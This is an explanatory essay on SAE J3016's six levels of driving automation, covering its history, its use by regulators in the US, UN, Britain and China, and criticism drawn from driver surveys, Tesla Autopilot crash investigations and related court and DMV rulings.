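# SAE J3016's levels of driving automation as a model for AI autonomy

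## What J3016 defines and how it reached its 2026 edition

SAE J3016 is a technical document that sorts driving automation features into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. These features take over some or all of the driving for more than a moment, for example by keeping a distance from the car ahead or by carrying passengers across a city with nobody at the wheel. A feature's level describes what it does and what a person still has to do, including who takes over when something fails. Regulators and carmakers use the levels, and AI researchers have copied them to grade how independently AI systems act.

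SAE International, which publishes J3016, is an association of more than 128,000 engineers and technical experts in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. Volunteers write and maintain its standards, and following them is voluntary, according to the foreword to its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the fourth of J3016's five editions.

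### Earlier ways of grading automation

Engineers were grading automation decades before carmakers sold much of it. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defined ten levels of automation in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 5, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At level 10, it acts alone, and the person may never find out.

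That ladder applied one scale to a whole job. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the job into four functions, each with its own scale: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system could then rate high on the first two and low on the last two, as when a radar display sorts the traffic and a human controller makes every decision.

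J3016 again uses a single scale, though SAE builds it from a division of driving into subtasks. The 2021 edition lists neither of these works among its references. Its direct ancestor was a 2013 report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), which defined five categories from "driver only" to "full automation". According to SAE International, its task force reviewed the report, discussed it with BASt and largely adopted the scheme. The task force added a sixth level for a system that can drive wherever a person can, and changed the names to fit. BASt's "high automation" became Level 3, "conditional", and its "full automation" became Level 4, "high". Although the BASt report dealt with legal duties, SAE describes its own levels as technical rather than legal.

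### The driving task and its limits

The levels rest on a definition of driving. Following a 1985 division by the traffic psychologist John Michon, SAE distinguishes strategic effort (whether, when and where to go), tactical effort (overtaking, changing lanes, choosing a speed) and operational effort (the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane). The *dynamic driving task* covers the tactical and operational parts and leaves out the strategic ones. It has six subtasks:

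1. steering
2. accelerating and braking
3. watching the road, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response to them
4. carrying out that response
5. planning manoeuvres
6. making the vehicle noticeable to others, with lights, horn, signals or gestures

A feature counts as driving automation only if it performs some of this work on a sustained basis, both while responding to events on the road and between them. SAE excludes automatic emergency braking because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a speed without responding to traffic. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front, is the standard example of Level 1.

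Every feature below Level 5 has an *operational design domain*, the conditions the manufacturer designed it for. These can include the type of road, the speed, the weather, the time of day, the region and the presence of lane markings. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 have to enforce their own domain, so they must not engage outside it. SAE doesn't require this at Levels 1 and 2, where the driver decides when it is appropriate to use the feature.

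*Fallback* is the response when the system fails or leaves its domain. A person performing the fallback may carry on driving, but a system has to bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure and the road, that can mean stopping in the lane, pulling onto the shoulder or returning to a depot. SAE treats fallback as a separate ability from driving because a system may drive competently inside its domain but have no safe way to handle its own failure.

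### Five questions, six levels

To place a feature, SAE International asks five questions in turn:

1. Does the system perform either the steering or the control of speed? If it performs neither, the feature is at Level 0.
2. Does it perform both at the same time? If only one, Level 1.
3. Does it also watch the road and respond to what is there? If not fully, Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback? If it sometimes needs a person for that, Level 3.
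5. Does it have a limited domain? If so, Level 4, and otherwise Level 5.

| Level and 2021 name | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver Assistance | Driver and system, one of the two tasks each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
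| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4: High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

SAE calls features at Levels 1 and 2 *driver support features*. A system at Levels 3 to 5 is an *automated driving system*, or ADS, because it performs the entire driving task while engaged. Level 1 and 2 features detect some objects, as adaptive cruise control must, but they cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to supervise throughout.

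At Level 3, the person no longer supervises the driving and becomes a *fallback-ready user*. This user does not have to watch the road or the system, but must be qualified and able to drive, and receptive both to the system's alerts and to obvious faults such as a burst tyre. SAE illustrates the difference between receptivity and monitoring with a fire alarm, which a person can notice without watching it. After the alert, which SAE calls a request to intervene, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over.

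"Unlimited" at Level 5 means that the system must manage any road and weather that a typically skilled person could reasonably manage, within its region of the world. In a white-out or a flood, it may pull over and wait. A system that could drive on every road in the United States would still be at Level 5 if it were kept out of Canada only for legal or business reasons.

### A traffic jam and a crash scene

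Suppose a car has a feature that handles stop-and-go traffic on motorways. It steers, brakes and keeps its distance. Then the queue reaches a crash that blocks the lane.

If the feature is at Level 2, the driver has been watching the road throughout and must respond to the crash scene without waiting for an alert. The driver brakes, steers round it and perhaps switches the feature off. The feature may never have recognised the obstruction. Under J3016 that would not count as a system failure, because the driver is there to cover momentary lapses that stem from a driver support feature's design limits.

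In SAE's example for Level 3, the system determines that it cannot handle a crash scene and issues a request to intervene. The person in the driver's seat, who may have been looking elsewhere, takes over and drives around the crash, so the car does not need to reach a minimal risk condition. If the person does not respond, the vehicle may brake to a stop in its lane and switch on its hazard lights. SAE calls this a *failure mitigation strategy*, a last-resort function of the vehicle that does not raise the feature's level. A feature that can pull over by itself when the shoulder is free is still Level 3 if it relies on a person in some of the situations within its domain that call for fallback.

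A Level 4 system may invite the person in the driver's seat to take over, but nobody has to respond. SAE International classes that person as a passenger, who may be asleep. If no one takes over, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition itself. A remote worker may look through the cameras and send a new path around an obstruction, as long as the system keeps driving. If the design relies on that worker to perform the fallback over a wireless link, the worker is a remote fallback-ready user and the feature is Level 3.

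A passer-by watching the three cars crawl along the motorway on a day without a crash could not tell them apart. They differ in how the manufacturer allocated duties beforehand, and the 2021 edition's rules for reading a level follow from that allocation.

### How to read a level

A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment. One car might offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway feature, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and be at Level 0 when its owner drives it unaided. "A Level 3 car" is therefore imprecise, and SAE recommends "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle". The exception is a vehicle built to operate driverless on every trip, because the feature's level is then also the vehicle's level.

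Manufacturers assign a feature's level instead of measuring it. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could establish the level conclusively. The level expresses design intent, meaning what the manufacturer built the feature to do and what it instructs the user to do. Poor performance by the feature or the user does not change the level. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle is still Level 5, and a person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the fallback-ready user, though no longer fit to take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 is a Level 4 feature even while a test driver supervises every mile. This rule keeps the human role stable, since a driver's duties should not depend on how well the software performs on a given day. It also means that a level is not evidence of how well a feature works, which critics of the scheme count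 against it.

SAE describes the levels as nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers are names and Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. The levels do still run in an order. Each of the first four questions adds to the work the system performs, the fifth removes the limits on where it performs that work, and SAE's own list of changes to the German scheme includes a "step-wise progression through the levels". The committee denies that this order ranks merit or technical sophistication, or predicts which products will come first.

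SAE also rejects fractional levels such as 2.5 or 4.7, and the term "partial Level 4." A system that can reach a minimal risk condition in most situations, but not all, is at Level 3. A fractional level would obscure whether a person has to be ready to take over, which is what the user most needs to know.

### The domain as a second axis

The ban on ranking makes most sense in light of the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system performs its role. SAE International calls the division of roles "orthogonal" to these conditions, but acknowledges that the taxonomy combines the two into one set of levels for simplicity. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep other traffic out and the route never varies. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, even though its level is lower.

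An accurate description therefore needs both the level and the domain, which SAE calls a *usage specification*. "Level 4" alone could mean a parking function or a taxi service across a whole city. The level is enough by itself only at Levels 0 and 5. A manufacturer may restrict a feature's domain to manage risks or because a wider service would be unprofitable, so a narrow domain does not prove that the technology is weak.

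The 2021 edition also rejects the word "autonomous", which most AI scales modelled on J3016 use freely. SAE notes that in robotics and AI research, the word once meant having the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but casual use broadened it to mean "automated". Some people now apply it only to Level 5 and others to every level, while some American state laws apply it from about Level 3 up. The word also obscures whether a vehicle depends on communication with outside entities for important functions, in which case "cooperative" is more accurate. In law, autonomy means self-government, which even the most advanced automated driving system lacks because it follows its algorithms and obeys its users' commands. SAE's definition of the driving task also excludes the choice of destination. The committee discourages "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic" on similar grounds,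 and avoids saying that a driver or a system "has control" because engineers and lawyers mean different things by it.

### From 2014 to 2026

The first edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), was an Information Report published in January. It was less detailed than later editions, listing all six levels but giving detailed definitions only for the top three. It used the term "driving mode" where later editions use "operational design domain". The trade magazine OEM Off-Highway's *Automated Driving* reported that its stated aims included common terminology and a clear account of the driver's role, if any, at each level.

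SAE reissued J3016 in September 2016 as a Recommended Practice, keeping the level names, numbers and functional distinctions. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) lists changes including a clearer basis for distinguishing Levels 0, 1 and 2, a more precise statement of the taxonomy's scope, and more definitions and examples. The June 2018 revision clarified the document further by adding terms, correcting a few errors and explaining concepts that readers often misunderstood, according to the rationale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*.

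SAE worked with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on the fourth edition, published in April 2021, through a joint group they had formed in 2018. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and terms for remote support among the chief revisions. The terms distinguish remote assistance, where a person advises a system that continues to drive, from remote driving, where the person performs the driving task from a distance. The edition was also the first to allow a vehicle built for driverless operation to be classed as Level 3, with its fallback-ready user elsewhere. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary report, describes J3016 as a shared vocabulary for technical work that expanded to include the human roles around it.

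ISO published a technically equivalent document, numbered 22736, in August 2021. A revision of that document began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, an entry in the project register of DIN, the German standards body.

The fifth edition followed in September 2026, with 52 pages, up from 30 in 2016 and 41 in 2021. Most visibly, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) replaces the levels' short names with new descriptors. Level 2's old name, "Partial Driving Automation", didn't indicate that the driver must supervise. Its new descriptor is driver support for steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary", and Level 1 has the same wording for steering or speed. Level 3, formerly "Conditional Driving Automation", is now automated driving under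 defined conditions, with human driving needed after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction. At Level 4, human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk", though a person may still have to drive after the motorway ends to reach the destination. Level 5 covers all conditions in which humans can drive.

SAE says the descriptors are meant to make the differences among levels easier to understand, and warns that they are not the definitions, which remain in the body of the document. The scope also now ends with a note that J3016 "is not a safety standard" and offers no guidance on how a system should drive safely. In 2021 the committee had already written, in a section of further discussion near the back, that J3016 imposes no requirements and that nobody should call a feature unsafe merely because it falls short of the definition of Level 4.

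The 2026 scope repeats two of the 2021 reading rules almost word for word. The level still depends on the feature engaged at the time, and roles still depend on the system's design, so a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control remains the driver. The 2026 scope does not mention fractional levels, the nominal reading or the word "autonomous", but the 2021 scope also left these to later sections, so their absence is not evidence that SAE has changed its position.

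## The case for the levels: a shared vocabulary for engineers and regulators

Engineers have argued about J3016 since its first edition, and the committee's defence of it is modest. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee when the 2021 edition appeared, told Brooke and Visnic, editors at SAE's magazine division, that the scheme is "a convention" and "could be other than it is". Wendling claimed that it is comprehensive and consistent, and that its critics need its vocabulary even to explain what they dislike about it.

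### A constitution for other standards

Wendling compared J3016 to a constitution. The standard defines the basic terms, and other SAE committees write narrower documents that must be consistent with them, such as J3131 on the architecture of automated driving systems and J3164 on vehicle manoeuvres. A committee working on lane changes can then start from an agreed definition of "dynamic driving task". SAE published J3016 jointly with ISO to extend this benefit abroad, and the two bodies removed much of the North American jargon.

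SAE International intends J3016 to clarify what the driver does, if anything, while a feature is engaged, to settle questions of scope for people writing laws and standards, and to provide a shorthand that saves time. It also intends the taxonomy to be descriptive, so a regulator can use the terms without endorsing any view of which products should be on the road.

The tenth-anniversary report, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, goes further, arguing that the standard helped the field learn. Remote support is one example. Wendling called the line between remote driving and remote assistance one of the thorniest issues the joint group had tackled, and companies running driverless taxis in mapped city districts particularly needed an answer. A taxi stuck behind a double-parked van is at Level 3 if a worker steers it round with a joystick, but at Level 4 if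 the worker only sends instructions.

The anniversary report also acknowledges that "hybrid visions" of driving automation have been hard to fit into the standard. SAE published the report as a history of its own standard, and it includes no comparison with a field that lacked one, so it is better evidence that J3016 changed as engineers learned than that J3016 caused the learning.

Wendling was firmest about the line between Levels 2 and 3. When suppliers began to advertise "Level 2-Plus", Wendling replied, "There are no in-betweens!" A feature that usually handles the whole driving task but sometimes fails without warning still needs an attentive driver, so it is Level 2. A company that called it Level 3 would risk serious liability, and its competitors would probably dispute the label publicly.

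*Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to J3016, describes a level and an operational design domain together as the developer's promise to the public. This casts the rule about design intent in a more favourable light, because a manufacturer that chooses a level also commits itself to what the user will and will not have to do. The promise is worth most when somebody can enforce it, and since the standard is voluntary, enforcement depends on regulators and courts.

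### How the numbers entered American regulation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, published its own five-level scale (0 to 4) in May 2013, eight months before the first edition of J3016. At Level 3, "limited self-driving automation", a driver was expected to be available for occasional control after a comfortable transition time. Level 4 covered every vehicle that could drive a whole trip without a person, whether it was a taxi confined to one district or a car that could go anywhere. For more than two years, the federal policy statement and the SAE document defined "Level 4" differently.

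In September 2016, NHTSA adopted SAE's definitions in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, giving engineers and regulators a shared vocabulary. The policy was guidance, so companies could ignore it. The definitions gained legal force in 2021, when NHTSA used them in an order requiring named companies to report crashes.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, the current version, took effect on 16 June 2025. It defines each of Levels 1 to 5 as "coterminous" with the April 2021 edition of J3016, so SAE's 2026 revision does not by itself change anyone's duties. The duty to report a crash applies if the driving automation feature was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company that fails to report can face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

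| Result of the crash | Level 2 feature | ADS (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage only, expected to exceed $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
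| Lesser damage, if the ADS vehicle was the only one involved or struck something | No report | Monthly report |

NHTSA justifies the extra duties in J3016's terms. According to its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), broader reporting is appropriate for an automated driving system (ADS) because it performs the entire driving task without driver involvement. One commenter asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 from the reporting order, but the agency refused because Level 2 reports had already informed numerous investigations. It kept the order in its current form and plans to make it a permanent regulation.

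NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on Level 2 crashes and about 5,400 on ADS crashes. These totals cannot show which kind of feature is safer, because the ADS figure includes minor collisions that Level 2 manufacturers do not have to report, and NHTSA does not collect the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate for either.

The order sorts vehicles into only two groups. Whether an ADS is at Level 3, 4 or 5 does not affect when its manufacturer must report, and NHTSA leaves determining the level to follow-up investigations. The agency also borrows J3016's rule about design intent. A prototype that its developer intends to become an ADS already counts as one, even with a safety operator on board, so a company cannot avoid the stricter duties by putting an employee behind the wheel.

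### Rules built on the concepts

Governments in the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations have mostly adopted SAE's concepts without its level numbers. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane, and in some versions change lanes, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. J3016 would class such a system as Level 3, but the regulation's definitions and general requirements do not use the number. They describe a "transition demand", by which the system hands driving back to the driver, and a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which the system must perform if the driver does not respond.

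The United Nations requires the minimum risk manoeuvre, whereas J3016 leaves such a stop optional at Level 3. The UN rules also include conditions that a taxonomy doesn't need. They originally capped speed at 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. Any film or game on the car's built-in displays must stop when the transition demand begins.

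The forum does cite the scale for supervised features. The introduction to its rules on driver control assistance systems places these systems at "SAE level 2".

The United Nations also makes clear in its rules that using such a system does not transfer the driver's responsibility. The level number identifies the kind of product the rules cover, while drivers learn what to do from the statement about responsibility.

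The forum went on to regulate automated driving as a whole, adopting the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed them together. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, test their product in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor it after sale. They must also present a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire dynamic driving task, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the requirement. Performing the entire task is also SAE's threshold for Level 3 and above, although the requirement does not mention a level number.

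Adoption in Geneva does not make the global technical regulation binding on American carmakers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the underlying agreement is expected to start its own process for incorporating all or part of the text, and must give its reasons if it cannot. Officials are still working out what the shared terms mean. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, reports that draft guidance from November 2026 interprets "real-time" performance of the driving task as allowing a system to combine its sensor data with maps.

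Britain moved furthest from SAE's wording. The test in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is whether a vehicle can travel "autonomously", a word SAE rejects, and do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The Act also creates three legal roles. An *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A *user-in-charge* sits in the vehicle and must respond to a transition demand, but is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while the feature is engaged. A *licensed operator* is responsible for trips that have no user-in-charge.

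These roles don't match the levels one to one. A user-in-charge could be in a car with a Level 3 feature, or in one with a Level 4 feature that works only on motorways. But the Act's main test is whether a person has to monitor the driving, which also separates Level 2 from Level 3.

### China keeps the numbers and adds duties

Chinese carmakers generally used SAE's levels until the country's own classification standard, GB/T 40429-2021, took effect on 1 March 2022, according to CnEVPost's *China's definition of driving automation levels comes into effect* (2022). That standard is still in force, and the standards China issued in 2026 are safety rules that build on it.

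China's classification keeps six levels and most of SAE's logic. Level 0, which it calls "emergency assistance", includes systems that watch the road and warn the driver or intervene briefly. Level 2 becomes "combined driver assistance", which avoids the suggestion of partial self-driving that SAE removed only in 2026. *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?*, an explainer from the time of the standard's release reposted by 天天值得买 (2026), adds that a Level 3 system must act to reduce the risk if the user ignores its request to take over. SESEC (2020), a European office that follows Chinese standards, had noted that the draft standard took J3016 as its reference but added requirements for risk mitigation and for monitoring whether the driver could take over.

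Those requirements have since become mandatory and more specific. GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, applies to Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, except for automated parking. 唐 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, that a Level 3 system must check that the driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt. At least every 30 seconds, it must also judge whether the driver is fit to take over, using at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head. A Level 3 system aims to stop at the roadside, clear of traffic, while a Level 4 system must aim for a safe area clear of traffic. One of the standard's drafters described the Level 4 requirement as the higher one.

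In China, a manufacturer that moves a feature from Level 3 to Level 4 changes its legal obligations. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the Supreme People's Court also issued guidance in September 2026 that provides remedies for misleading statements about a vehicle's level of automation. Wendling predicted this kind of liability five years earlier.

### Drive Pilot and the question of who is responsible

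If a level tells people who is responsible, that should be clear for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, one of the first Level 3 features on sale. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved it under UN Regulation 157 in December 2021, and Mercedes began selling it in the S-Class and the electric EQS in May 2022. It worked in dense traffic on about 13,000 kilometres of German motorway, at up to 60 km/h and only in favourable conditions. Nevada and California accepted Drive Pilot in 2023, with a limit of 40 miles per hour. In December 2024 the German authority approved a version that can drive at up to 95 km/h behind another vehicle in the right-hand lane.

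While the feature was engaged, the person in the driver's seat could watch a film but could not sleep or climb into the back. When the system reached the end of its domain, it gave increasingly urgent signals and allowed that person up to ten seconds to take over. If nobody responded, it braked to a controlled stop, switched on the hazard lights, placed an emergency call and unlocked the doors.

This closely matches J3016's account of Level 3, but German law differs. J3016 treats the person as a fallback-ready user who is not driving, whereas the Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, says that anyone who activates such a function and uses it to control the car is still the driver. That driver may look away from the road, but must take over without delay when the system asks, or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer work as intended. According to Wendling, German law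 also bars the system from handing over the driving in a situation too urgent for a person to manage, so the system has to deal with the emergency first.

Under the separate rules on compensation, the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable to an injured person regardless of fault, and compulsory insurance normally pays. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. The insurer may try to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

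Around the launch, Mercedes representatives told journalists that the company would accept responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot caused while engaged. Many reports shortened this to "Mercedes is liable", but the company was already liable for defects under product liability law, and its statement could not cancel the keeper's liability or excuse a driver who ignored a request to take over. The user of the same feature would be in a different legal position in Britain, where a user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for how the car drives. The level describes the job that the manufacturer has given the user, but the legal consequences of doing that job badly depend on national law.

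Drive Pilot's commercial record is weaker than its legal one. German press reports in January 2026 said that Mercedes was leaving it out of the updated S-Class because of high costs and low demand. In December the company was due to open early access in selected Californian cities to MB.Drive Assist Pro, which steers, accelerates and brakes from door to door under the driver's continual supervision. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes this as a strategic pivot away from Level 3, but does not report a formal end to Drive Pilot sales. One advantage of the new system is that Mercedes can cover far more roads without seeking approval for a feature that lets drivers look away. Walford classifies it as "SAE Level 2++", a level found in no edition of J3016.

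### Numbers and definitions

Regulators have relied mostly on two of J3016's distinctions: whether the system performs the entire driving task, and whether a person must be ready to take over. The UN and Britain based detailed rules on these distinctions, with little or no use of the level numbers. NHTSA cites all the numbers but bases its reporting duties on the first distinction alone. China is the main exception. Its safety standard sets different obligations for Levels 3 and 4, though officials had to add those obligations themselves.

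The German report of 2013 and NHTSA's scale of the same year had already separated a driver who supervises from one who may look away, so Wendling's suggestion that nobody could have the argument without J3016 goes too far. J3016's contribution was to get engineers and officials in several countries to draw that line in nearly the same place and describe it in similar terms. The numbers helped the vocabulary spread because they are easy to remember and cite. They are also easy to stretch, as "Level 2++" shows, whereas whether the driver has to watch the road is a yes-or-no question.

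## The case against the levels: misled drivers and no measure of safety

Under J3016, a person who uses a Level 2 feature is driving the whole time, but many owners don't see it that way. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a survey of 604 regular users of three Level 2 systems, conducted for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. The systems differ in what they let the driver do, according to IIHS's account of the survey, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022).

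| System | Users surveyed | Hands on the wheel | If the driver steers | Comfortable treating it as self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise (General Motors) | 200 | Not needed for long periods | Lane centring pauses | 53% |
| Autopilot (Tesla) | 202 | Needed | Lane centring switches off | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist (Nissan/Infiniti) | 202 | Needed | Lane centring stays on | 12% |

All three systems are at Level 2, so the level can't explain a spread from 12% to 53%. Design probably explains some of it, and advertising may too, since the Super Cruise commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. But the owners also differed in age. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50 and a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and Mueller and colleagues warn that their results may not generalise. "Comfortable" also describes an attitude. Lockouts, in which the system switches off and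 won't restart because the driver has kept ignoring its warnings, are a better clue to behaviour. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said this had happened to them, though some had mistaken a brief pause for a lockout.

An earlier survey, reported in IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), tested the effect of names. More than 2,000 drivers each judged two of five Level 2 systems, knowing only the systems' names and not their brands. Asked whether it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, 48% said yes for "Autopilot" and 33% or fewer for each of the others. Six per cent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, against 3% for the rest. The hands-off question is an awkward test because one of the systems, Super Cruise, did allow hands-off driving, but "Autopilot" also drew more approval for reading and texting, which no Level 2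 system permits. Nobody told the respondents the level, so we can't tell from the survey whether the words "Level 2" would have helped them.

### Autopilot on the road

The best evidence of what such beliefs lead to comes from an investigation of Autopilot that NHTSA closed in April 2024. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot being off. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024) divides the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or at least brake for. In 145, the car slid off a slippery road, and in 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the speed control stayed on.

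Investigators could determine how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59, an attentive driver would have been able to see it for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten or more. Vehicle data from 135 incidents showed that 82% of drivers braked in the last second or not at all. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) says these drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for staying engaged. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a permissive system with weak monitoring of the driver. It also criticised the name Autopilot and the way Autosteer resisted drivers who tried to steer and then switched off.

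These findings don't give a crash rate. Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. The findings show how people crashed with Autopilot engaged, but not whether they would have crashed less often without it.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, under the title "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse", and updated their software to strengthen the warnings. By January 2026 it had updated all but about 24,000 of them, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA doubted the remedy and opened a new investigation, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), on the day it closed the original one. Within two weeks it had told Tesla of at least 20 crashes in updated cars. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024)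 reported that when the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, the update made no difference to when the warnings began.

Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable feature, also needs a supervising driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one fatal, in glare, airborne dust and similar conditions. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired or alerted the driver only just before impact. NHTSA upgraded the inquiry in March 2026. In November, Hill and Parkinson identified further deaths in heavily redacted federal records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

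Such a record can list a driving system as "engaged" even if the system wasn't to blame for the crash. After a Model 3 crashed into a Texas house and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### The jury and the motor vehicle department

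In one such crash, in April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", but the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

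The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit as pending and records a brief arguing that the verdict would impose a duty to fit features that are not standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

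California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of advertising driver assistance as if it were autonomy. Tesla replied that it repeatedly told drivers to supervise, and that "full self-driving capability" described what the cars would do after future software updates (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024). An administrative judge disagreed, writing that Tesla's choice of names belonged to a "long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity that misleads buyers (Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026). In December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

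Tesla complied, and the threat of suspension lapsed in February 2026, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla renamed the feature from "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It has nonetheless sued to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

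Buyers have had less success than the state. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out an order that let thousands of Californians sue as a group, because the drivers could not show that they had all seen the disputed claim about the cars' hardware. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the judges did not decide whether the claim was false. The drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

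### The name, the monitoring and the standard

Driver monitoring looks like the largest fault, followed by the product's name. People crashed while meeting the requirements of the system that was supposed to keep them watching the road, and neither a better name nor a better taxonomy would have changed those requirements. The name plainly misleads some people, but "Super Cruise" suggests less automation than "Autopilot", and Super Cruise users were the most willing to treat the car as self-driving.

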